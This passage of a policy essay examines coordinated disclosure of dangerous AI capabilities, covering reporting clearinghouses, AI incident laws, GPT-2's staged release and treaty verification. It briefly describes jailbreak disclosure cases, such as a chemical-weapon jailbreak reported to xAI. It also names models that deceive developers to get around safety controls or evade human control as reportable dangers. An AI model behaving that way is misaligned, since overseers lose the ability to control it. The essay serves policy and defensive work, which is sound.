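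The report also raised the idea of sharing the most hazardous capabilities only with organisations that met certain conditions, such as accepting random inspections by other members or by an outside agency they all trusted. If the group concluded that wider release was harmless, it would publish. The report offered these ideas as questions for further research and warned that companies might use security as an excuse to protect their commercial interests. It did not suggest a deadline, so such an institution could withhold a result indefinitely, as the journal could have done with the botulinum sequence.

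In 2023 Anthropic called for AI developers to tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* compares this to CVD and says the company was piloting the process with other laboratories. Another developer is a useful recipient if its models have the same problem, because it can change or restrict them. But it is also the recipient best able to copy a capability that its models lack.

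In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers receive reports only if they contribute their own. This gives companies a reason to take part, but it doesn't stop them from using what they learn to catch up with competitors. The scheme therefore shares details of how developers build their models only with governments, while other developers and independent experts receive evidence of dangerous capabilities, test results and mitigations. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that the two kinds of information overlap. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions safely may also make it more capable.

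### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) recommends that the US Congress create a central office to receive reports of dual-use AI capabilities. The memo summarises a longer proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien and co-authors. A dual-use capability here is one that could seriously threaten security or public safety, though it may also help defenders. Examples include helping a novice make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control.

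The proposal borrows the roles of finder, coordinator and defender from CVD. Finders would include developers, the evaluators they hire, government testers and independent researchers. They would report to a coordinator, preferably a government office, which would identify the serious reports and send them to the right defenders. Defenders would include government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and DNA synthesis companies. Unlike in ordinary CVD, the developer would often be the finder, and the coordinator would look for others who could reduce the harm.

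O'Brien and co-authors interviewed 66 people from government, industry, universities and civil society, and revised the proposal as the interviews progressed. The interviews did not test the proposal, and interviewees did not necessarily support it. Many independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company unsure what it must report may report too much to avoid penalties, or too little if it doubts that the law protects it.

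The proposal describes four gaps in the arrangements of 2024.

| Gap | Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests were unreliable, and experts disagreed about which capabilities were dangerous | Fund the US AI Safety Institute to test models or oversee companies' tests |
| Reporting | Companies feared leaks and penalties, and their staff lacked whistleblower protection | Legal protection, a standard form and a clear place to report |
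| Coordination | No office had the powers and staff to pass reports to everyone who needed them | Appoint and fund a coordinator |
| Defence | No agency clearly owned some risks, such as models that deceive people or act on their own | Give a lead agency responsibility for each type of risk |

A model might work out classified information about nuclear weapons, and the person testing it could then break the law by receiving the answer. Someone who wanted to prove that a model could design an illegal drug might have to make the drug. A company therefore needs legal protection for the test as well as for the report.

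The coordinator would start with about 15 staff and $8 million a year, enough for an estimated 100 to 1,000 reports. Most would come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. Anthropic alone has sent far more reports than that to software maintainers, but each report to the coordinator could be much harder to assess, since the staff would have to judge whether a test result meant that people could do real harm.

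Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted to put the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, because it was already receiving some reports. In the longer proposal, O'Brien and co-authors considered the bureau, the AI Safety Institute, the Department of Energy and CISA, but found no obvious home. Companies might be more open with the institute because it was not a regulator. If the government did not create an office, an independent body such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, could do the work. An independent body could probably hire faster, but O'Brien and co-authors preferred a government office because the reports would be sensitive.

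A report would cover the dangerous capabilities a developer had tested for, the results, the computing power used in training and the steps taken to reduce the risk. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques. The coordinator would learn that the capability existed and how strong it was, without holding most of what a thief would need to reproduce it. Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to receive descriptions of architecture, data and training methods, because officials cannot judge a system they do not understand. The disagreement is about whether the government can keep those details secret. Leaving them out is safer at first, and officials who doubted a result could ask to test the model itself.

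### The cyber and biology scenarios

O'Brien and co-authors illustrated the process with two invented cases. In the cyber case, a developer finds partway through training a model that the model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the developer protects the model against theft. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in systems across several industries so that the owners can fix them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

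The outcome depends on whether defenders have a year and use it to fix the most important flaws. Project Glasswing resembled this scenario, but a rival model matched much of Mythos Preview's performance within weeks, and maintainers left most of the reported open-source flaws unpatched. A government coordinator might have chosen a broader group of defenders than Anthropic did, but it would not have given volunteer maintainers more time unless it also paid for the repairs.

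In the biology case, academic researchers test a new version of an AI tool for designing viruses before its release. They get it to produce many more designs that are likely to work by adding software around it and training it further. Forecasts suggest that many other people could build a similar tool within six to 12 months. The researchers tell the company, which tells the coordinator. If the company stays silent and no law requires it to report, the researchers can go to the coordinator directly.

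The Department of Defense or the health department then leads the response. A defence laboratory tests the finding experimentally, and officials may ask the developer to limit access to people who belong to a recognised institution and have a reasonable purpose. DNA companies work on screening that does not depend on resemblance to known pathogens. The tool could also attach a signed certificate to each design, recording the user's request, so that a DNA company could check for signs of harmful intent before filling the order. Other agencies use the tool to develop vaccines.

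These measures address different parts of the danger, but slow progress on DNA screening suggests they may not be ready in time. The certificates would work only if DNA companies refused designs without one, since an attacker could remove it. The laboratory check is also risky because other governments might find it hard to distinguish a military laboratory making newly designed viruses for defence from one developing a weapon.

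Both scenarios also require, as O'Brien and co-authors state, that attackers either do not yet know the capability is available or have no access to a system that has it. An open-weight release immediately gives attackers access. A public announcement reveals that the capability exists, though defenders may still have time if the model stays on its developer's servers.

### When the public would be told

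The proposal aims to give defenders as much time as possible before a capability becomes public. O'Brien and co-authors suggested a deadline for developers to report to the coordinator, citing a US law that gives infrastructure operators 72 hours to report a cyber incident. But the proposal sets no date for publication, and it would not require the coordinator or the defenders to tell the public.

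The people holding the report could therefore keep it secret for as long as they wanted. The developer might want to avoid bad publicity, and an agency might want to hide its slow response. A finder could still publish, but O'Brien and co-authors hope clear reporting channels and response times would make that less likely. They don't explain what a finder should do if defenders receive a report and do nothing.

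The proposal also lacks a rule for deciding whether the government may use a reported capability to attack. Kraprayoon and colleagues mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process only as an existing way for agencies to coordinate. The longer proposal says that the United States could credibly signal to other countries that it does not intend to turn a capability into a weapon, but doesn't explain how they could check. It leaves the NSA off the list for the cyber working group, but that would do little to keep the capability from intelligence agencies if CISA reported it to the National Security Council, as in the scenario.

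A yearly review of each finding kept secret, like the one in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, would be a modest improvement, because someone would at least have to explain why the secrecy should continue. Civilian agencies, the developer and the finder should all have a say, because an intelligence service would have the strongest reason to extend the secrecy.

### Gold Eagle

The 2024 proposal by Kraprayoon and colleagues relied on a reporting requirement that no longer exists. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to give the government safety-test results for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The proposal's fallback was voluntary reporting, under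 contracts that would limit what agencies could do with the information.

The United States now has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, but it is for a different kind of report than AI capability findings. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the government launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Pentagon, and participation is voluntary for AI developers and infrastructure companies. The White House (2026) said open-source partners helped build it.

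Gold Eagle handles software flaws that AI systems find. It is supposed to stop several organisations from searching the same code, confirm which flaws are real, remove duplicates, and get patches first to the systems that most need them. These tasks match the problems Anthropic had with its own findings. Gold Eagle passes confirmed flaws to vendors through VINCE, the reporting platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, so it adds a stage to the existing CVD system rather than replacing it. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), reprinted by Mondaq, finders should still send traditional vulnerability reports directly to VINCE and report active attacks through separate channels.

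A developer could therefore report a thousand software flaws to Gold Eagle without reporting on the model that found them. Officials might infer from the flaws that the model was unusually capable, but they would not learn how often it succeeded, what else it could do or who had access to it. If the same model could help design a biological virus, the developer would have no reason to report that to a clearinghouse for software flaws.

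The order assigns the director of the NSA, among other officials, to the clearinghouse, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. This gives companies some reason to worry that an agency with an interest in exploiting unpatched flaws will see them. American companies have less reason to worry than companies in China because they can report a flaw to the vendor without telling the government. But a voluntary system depends on companies' trust, and public rules on what the NSA may do with the reports would help keep it.

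Companies also want legal protection before they share. A 2015 law shields them from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory penalties when they share information about cyber threats. In early September, Wiley's lawyers warned that the law would expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it. They suggested that contracts with Gold Eagle might replace some of the protection. In 2024, O'Brien and co-authors wanted similar protection for capability reports, which can reveal more about a company's products than a report of someone else's software flaw.

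### Laws on AI incidents and capabilities

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. This last category comes close to a capability finding because it doesn't require that anyone was harmed.

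The largest developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could reveal a dangerous capability before a model is released. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which addresses part of the reporting gap. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary of incident reports without naming the companies or giving enough detail for readers to repeat the incidents.

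New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with California's usual 15 days. A short deadline is useful if other companies need to protect themselves against the same failure, though the first report may contain little more than the fact that something went wrong.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign the code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on the EU market. The report covers the model's capabilities, the risks they create and the safeguards. This is the closest current arrangement to regular reporting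 of capabilities.

| Rule or programme | What it covers | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 rules | Software flaws | Industry ministry | Within 48 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Software flaws under attack and severe security incidents | National response team and ENISA | First warning within 24 hours |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found by AI | US agencies, then vendors | Voluntary |
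| California's SB 53 | AI incidents, and summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Usually 15 days for incidents and three months for summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | AI incidents | State government | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI incidents, and capabilities of the most powerful models | AI Office | Without undue delay for incidents, by market release for capabilities |

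A developer that finds a dangerous capability and withholds the model, as Anthropic did in April 2026, may have little to report under these laws, because no incident has occurred and the European report is due only when the model goes on the market. California's summaries of internal risk are the most likely to include the finding, but they could arrive months after the discovery. The state office that receives them has no duty to warn the power companies, hospitals and software makers that would need time to prepare.

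## What serves as a patch for a dangerous capability

An early warning is useful only if the people who get it can do something before the finding becomes public. For a software flaw, they can usually write a patch. When OpenAI held back a language model in 2019, it had to work out what people should do in the meantime.

### GPT-2, released in four stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that predicted the next word of a text and could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It first published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the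 full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes a broader hope that the delay would also give others time to prepare for misuse and give society time to adapt.

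OpenAI's research partners used the delay to measure the danger. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. A weakness of that comparison is that several small increases can add up to a large one. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI saw no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the released versions, but conceded that it could not be aware of all threats.

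The closest thing to a patch was a detector built by OpenAI, which recognised about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. The difference matters because people write most text. If one article in 100 came from a machine and the detector was wrong about 5% of both kinds, people would have written about five out of six of the articles it flagged. With an error rate of 0.1%, the figure would be one in eleven. OpenAI published the detector anyway to help researchers, knowing that it would also help people practise evading it.

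Other groups soon replicated GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. Some of them cooperated. The AI company Hugging Face and a team in Seattle also adopted staged release, and the independent researcher Conor Leahy, who had planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, decided against it after talking to the company and other researchers.

That same August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students at Brown University had replicated the full model without waiting for OpenAI to release it. The students had used about $50,000 of cloud computing and had no previous experience of language modelling. They put the parameters online, arguing that many others could replicate the model and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. By November other developers had released even larger models, and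 OpenAI finished its schedule mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

The delay therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months of the planned nine. It produced useful measurements and probably had few drawbacks, but there is no sign that readers were much better protected in November than in February.

### When publication helps the defender

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its plan an experiment in responsible disclosure. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students, thought a delay of several months was too long because software embargoes often last about one month. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns against borrowing from computer security to support either side.

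A publication can help both attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. They gain most if they can apply the knowledge but would not have discovered it themselves. The same holds for defenders, but they also need a solution to exist, people to work on it, and an easy way to spread it.

Software usually meets these conditions. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Other fields meet the conditions less well. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys. In the 1960s, designs for enriching uranium would have helped a country build a bomb but not a shelter.

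Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble these harder cases because it can take a person's place in everyday interactions. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody wants to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

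That account of software now looks too optimistic. Most of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported in 2026 were still unpatched in November, and the PHP fix was slow to reach servers. Copying a patch takes almost no effort, but somebody still has to write, check and install it.

Shevlane and Dafoe's account of AI fits GPT-2 well but the Paraphrase Project badly. In the latter case, AI tools had created the danger, but the repair was needed in DNA screening software, which its makers could patch quickly. Mythos Preview also threatened software more than social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe allowed for such cases, writing that the difficulty of defence depends on whether an attack exploits a digital, physical or social system. Since then, some of the most serious AI findings have turned out to involve threats to digital systems.

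They also consider the excuse that delay is pointless because somebody else will publish soon. If every laboratory reasons this way, nobody delays, so they advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for writing a common rule, but a laboratory that follows it alone may give up the benefits of publishing without protecting anyone. Leahy, for example, kept his copy of GPT-2 private, but the Brown students released theirs.

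### Six substitutes for a patch

The cases so far suggest six measures that could serve as a patch. They differ in who has to act and in whether they would still work after the release of an open-weight model with the same capability.

| Measure | Who must act | Time needed | How others can check | Once an open-weight model has the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the model | Its developer | Weeks of testing before launch, and disputed for later fixes | Outside testers try to get round them | Fails, because users can remove them |
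| Withdrawing or restricting the model | Its developer, or a government | Hours for a hosted model | Users lose access, but a stolen copy could go unnoticed | Fails, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Repairing the target | Maintainers and users | Days to years | Scans for unpatched machines | Works |
| A check at a supply point | The companies that sell what an attacker needs | Weeks to write, months to test and install | Trial orders | Works on anyone who has to buy there |
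| A medical countermeasure | Researchers, manufacturers and health agencies | Under a year to test an existing drug, often years for a new one | Laboratory tests and stock counts | Works against the agents it covers |
| Social preparation | Institutions and the public | Years, with no clear end | Surveys and exercises, at best | Works in part |

Safeguards usually come first because developers can add them to a model without anyone else's help. But they are hard to verify, since one that has passed every test may still fail against the next person who tries. The US government cut off access to Fable 5 three days after its launch, reportedly over a single jailbreak.

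Users who train an open-weight model further for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken its safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites research in which this happened and standard tests often missed the change.

Restricting access is faster and easier to understand, but it depends on keeping the parameters secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and meant to publish the parameters later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the parameters leaked after 12 days.

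Somebody also has to decide who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests a neutral "staged release board", so that outside auditors don't have to fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. A board with members from power, water and healthcare might have noticed sooner that Project Glasswing's first group included too few organisations from those sectors.

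Safeguards and access limits act on only one developer's model and leave everyone else as exposed as before. They give others time to make repairs, but only until someone publishes the parameters of an equally capable model. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, as AISI estimated for cyber skills, a three-month repair can be finished in time, but a year-long one cannot.

The other measures protect people whichever model an attacker uses. But a repair fixes only one flaw, a supply check works only against attackers who have to buy their materials, and a drug works only against particular germs or toxins.

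Social preparation means changing what people and institutions do. For instance, a company could require staff to call the chief executive back on a known number before moving money. One company can make that change in a week, but it would take years for most companies to make it, and nobody would know when enough of them had.

Given these differences, a disclosure deadline would be more useful if it were based on the progress of software maintainers or DNA companies. A developer that counts its own safeguards as the fix can declare the problem solved on launch day, when those groups have barely begun. Outsiders could also check the groups' progress by scanning machines for unpatched software or placing trial orders with DNA companies.

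### Flaws in the model itself

CVD carries over most directly to jailbreaks. An outsider can report a jailbreak, the developer can change the safeguards, and on a hosted model the change reaches every user at once, with no patch gap. In this respect the developer is better placed than PHP's maintainers were.

Developers have nonetheless been slow to adopt the rest of the practice. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for such reports. For chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, both companies require the finder to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Rich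 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Both authors work in the field they want to reform, and Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers. But their comparison of Anthropic's own policies supports their case. After the government's intervention over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks that requires no such agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other developers whose models have the same flaw. If this is safe for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic should explain why people who find biological ones must stay silent permanently. One possible reason is that publishing a biological jailbreak could cause irreversible harm, but that is an argument for withholding the prompts, and the finder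 could still reveal that the flaw existed.

How long a fix takes is disputed. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) partly supports Google's view. It describes design failures that all models of a similar type share, that better training data does not fix, and that may have no solution with current technology. Both sides could be right, because blocking the reported jailbreak is a much smaller job than removing the weakness behind it. A 30-day deadline might be long enough to block the jailbreak but could expire before the developer fixes the underlying weakness.

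Cattell and Ghosh also point out that users of a hosted model often can't see which version they are using, and can't reproduce a flaw after the developer has dealt with it. A finder may therefore have trouble proving that the flaw existed. Publishing a hash commitment to the report on the day of discovery would at least show that the finder had written it by then.

The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) gave this as a reason for shared reporting. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields and used different categories. Eight systems offered some coordination with other organisations, but recipients did not pass reports on by default. A finder who wants to warn five developers therefore has to fill in five forms, and a non-disclosure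 agreement with the first may make it unclear whether the finder can contact the other four.

Several plans exist for a central reporting channel. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres where developers would subscribe to reports about their models and government agencies to reports on topics such as cybersecurity. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool that turns a single submission into a standard report and can send it to several developers and coordinators, including CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. It would later publish how long each developer took, which would do for AI developers what Project Zero's public list does for software vendors. All three schemes depend on developers agreeing to take part.

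Even a perfect channel would deal only with access to the capability. Blocking a jailbreak closes one way of getting dangerous help from a model, but the model can still give that help to anyone who finds another way. Other developers' models may give it without a jailbreak. The Centre for Future Generations notes that in 2025 Anthropic flagged Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By July, an updated open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so the DeepSeek model may have been less dangerous, but if it was equally dangerous, Anthropic's safeguards gave no protection against it.

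The delay before publishing a jailbreak can therefore have a clear end. Once every affected hosted model has a fix, publishing the method does limited harm, because people who use open-weight models can usually remove the safeguards without it. But a report that models can help build a weapon stays relevant as long as any available model can do so.

### Persuasion and cheaper training

Some findings have no fix. Suppose a developer learns that its model changes people's political opinions far more effectively than a human campaigner does. No vendor can release a patch that makes voters less susceptible. The developer can restrict its own model, but the model uses the same skill to explain and argue for legitimate purposes, and another developer may set no limits.

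Detection would help only a little. Attackers can train a model to evade a detector, and Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the makers of Grover, a fake-news generator, removed the articles their detector caught, the detector had more trouble with the rest. Checking telephone calls for artificial voices might mean monitoring everyone's conversations. Warning the public is easy, but people who learn to distrust what they read may also stop believing things that are true.

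The only remaining defence is social preparation, which secrecy would delay because people can't prepare for a danger they don't know about. The developer should publish at once that the capability exists and how strong it is, so that election officials, platforms and schools can start to respond. It should withhold the training method, which would help a propagandist far more than a voter. A 90-day deadline would only delay the harm from publishing the method, because no future repair will make it safe to publish.

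Methods that make powerful AI cheaper to build raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 specialised chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's benchmark score with eight newer chips in about three hours, for $73. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Part of the drop came from better hardware. The new run used about 220 times fewer chip-hours, but each newer chip does much more work in an hour, so the figures don't show how much of the saving came from better methods.

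*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months through better methods alone, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At the central estimate, a developer could match a three-year-old model with about a twentieth of the computing.

More efficient training methods weaken one of the few checks on AI development. Powerful models have needed large, expensive data centres, and some laws use the amount of computing to decide which models need closer attention. With a more efficient method, a model can have the same capability but fall below the legal threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold, but they would soon have to lower it again, and each time it would cover more harmless work.

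A training method can't be patched because it works as its inventors intended and has no flaw to fix. It also helps honest users, for example by letting them run a model on their own device and keep their data private. If nobody becomes better protected during a delay, coordinated vulnerability disclosure gives no reason to wait.

Delaying publication of a cheaper training method helps in one case. If people would use the resulting models to attack software that maintainers are steadily fixing, each month of secrecy has some value. The finder should then track the maintainers' progress, since the method itself won't change. The delay only helps while the method stays secret, which is unlikely to last because every developer is looking for ways to cut costs. Karpathy's improvements, for example, drew on work that others had published.

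A finder who can't identify anyone made safer by waiting has to choose between publishing the method and keeping it secret indefinitely. Calling indefinite secrecy a delay hides the fact that someone will have to keep justifying it.

### The cases compared

The table applies the background section's four questions to each case.

| Case | Who could fix it | How soon | Who else found it | Who heard early |
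|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howyar, 2024 | Seven vendors and Microsoft | 189 days | Nobody known | Vendors, CERT/CC and Microsoft |
| Project Zero's list, 2026 | The vendor | Within 60 days for 36 of 57 closed reports | Unknown | The vendor, while the public learned only that a report existed |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017 | Makers of chips and operating systems | About six months for partial fixes | Several research teams | A core group, then selected customers |
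| Dirty Frag, 2026 | Kernel maintainers and Linux distributors | About a week for the kernel, longer for distributors | At least one person from the public fix, and perhaps others independently | Linux distributors |
| PHP, 2026 | PHP's maintainers and distributors | About ten weeks | Wiz, and possibly an attacker | Security companies, distributors and governments |
| H5N1, 2011 to 2012 | Vaccine makers and health agencies | No new fix during the delay | Nobody known, though skilled laboratories probably could | The US biosecurity board, the journals and WHO's meeting |
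| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | The CDC, with an existing antitoxin | Under a year after it got the sample | Nobody known | US agencies, without the sequence |
| Paraphrase Project, 2023 | Makers of four screening tools | A week or two for the first patch, months to test it | Nobody known | The makers and a few officials, then the consortium |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Software companies and volunteer maintainers | About 12% of reported open-source flaws patched in seven months | OpenAI matched much of the capability within 23 days | About 50 organisations, later about 200 |
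| GPT-2, 2019 | Nobody in particular | No fix | More than five groups within six months | Research partners |
| Jailbreaks, 2026 | The developer of each affected model | Disputed | Unknown | Usually one developer |

In each case, some people learned of the finding before the public did, and the delay was most useful when they could act on it. Howyar's vendors and the makers of screening software received what they needed and produced a fix. The CDC had a possible treatment for the botulinum toxin but lacked the sample to test it on. The experts who read the H5N1 papers could judge the danger but had no vaccine to distribute.

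The secrets lasted longest when few people were looking for the same thing. Hardly anyone was examining Howyar's start-up program or rewriting toxin genes to test screening software. Many laboratories were building larger language models in 2019 and better coding models in 2026, so others soon caught up with GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. Others will probably also catch up quickly on capabilities that come from general progress in AI, so a developer should expect a head start of weeks or months.

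How smoothly these repairs went depended more on the number of people who had to act than on the field. The Paraphrase Project involved AI and biology, yet its repair went more smoothly than the one for PHP, ordinary software that runs on servers all over the world.

In most of the software and biology cases, the full details eventually came out, as did GPT-2. But the Paraphrase team still withholds some of its data, and Anthropic still offers its least restricted Mythos models only to vetted users.

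## Delayed disclosure as a rule in an AI treaty

Finders and vendors argue about when to publish a software flaw, but most of them want it fixed. The parties to an AI treaty would be rivals, and each would suspect the others of using safety research as cover for forbidden work. A delayed-disclosure rule would have to address that suspicion as well as slow the spread of dangerous methods.

### What the other parties need to see

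Suppose a government laboratory tests whether an existing model can break into a power company's network. The other parties to the treaty need to know that the laboratory is testing that model and not training a stronger one, but they don't need the prompts that got the model into the network. If the laboratory published those prompts, attackers could use them, and the other parties still wouldn't know what else the laboratory was doing.

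In a treaty, transparency means that the other parties can tell whether exempt research is what the party doing it claims. A few inspectors can often establish this from facts such as which model the laboratory used, how many chips it ran and who took part. Publication gives everyone the content of the research, which lets other scientists find mistakes and defenders prepare, but a government can publish one project while hiding another.

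Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that, with the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one. A laboratory that only tests existing models could therefore link its chips with slow cables, and inspectors could check that it wasn't training models by examining the cables instead of reading its prompts.

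This doesn't work for research on training methods, because whether the treaty allows such a project depends on its content. A technique meant to make models more honest may also make them more capable, and an inspector can't rule that out without understanding the technique. Delay is most useful for findings like these, but also hardest to arrange.

### Safety research in current proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

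Better training methods would let developers build stronger models within those limits, so the draft also restricts research. Article VIII covers research on more powerful or much cheaper ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. It does not cover research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

The article contains no separate exemption for safety research, so a safety project could go ahead freely only if it fell outside the restricted categories. An international research division, with a representative from every party, would sort restricted work into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and open it to the division for review. They would have to prevent "prohibited" research, and could not fund, teach or publish it. If a researcher came across a prohibited result by accident, a national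 agency would contain it and report it to the division.

The draft lets the parties see research without publishing it. But Article VIII sets no date for releasing a prohibited result, so it imposes secrecy rather than a delay. Scher and colleagues compare it to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private company produced it. Under CVD, by contrast, the finder publishes unless there is a reason to wait.

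Reports of accidental discoveries are a weak point. If a laboratory stumbled on a much cheaper way to train models, its report would go to a research division staffed by every party, including those best able to use the discovery. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and they want chip inspectors to see only the information necessary for their work. The research division would need a similar rule.

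An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and took some of its principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention. No government has adopted either draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US-China agreement of September 2026 is far narrower. After a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

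In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. On that reading, a dangerous capability that a laboratory found in a test would not be a reason to use it, because nothing had yet gone wrong. Triolo also thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information they sent through it.

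The dialogue could come closer to safety research. Before the November round, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Testing methods are much easier to share than test results. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

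Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the two agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Two governments that have not put such a general principle in writing are unlikely to open their laboratories to each other soon.

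### Chemical plants and missile tests

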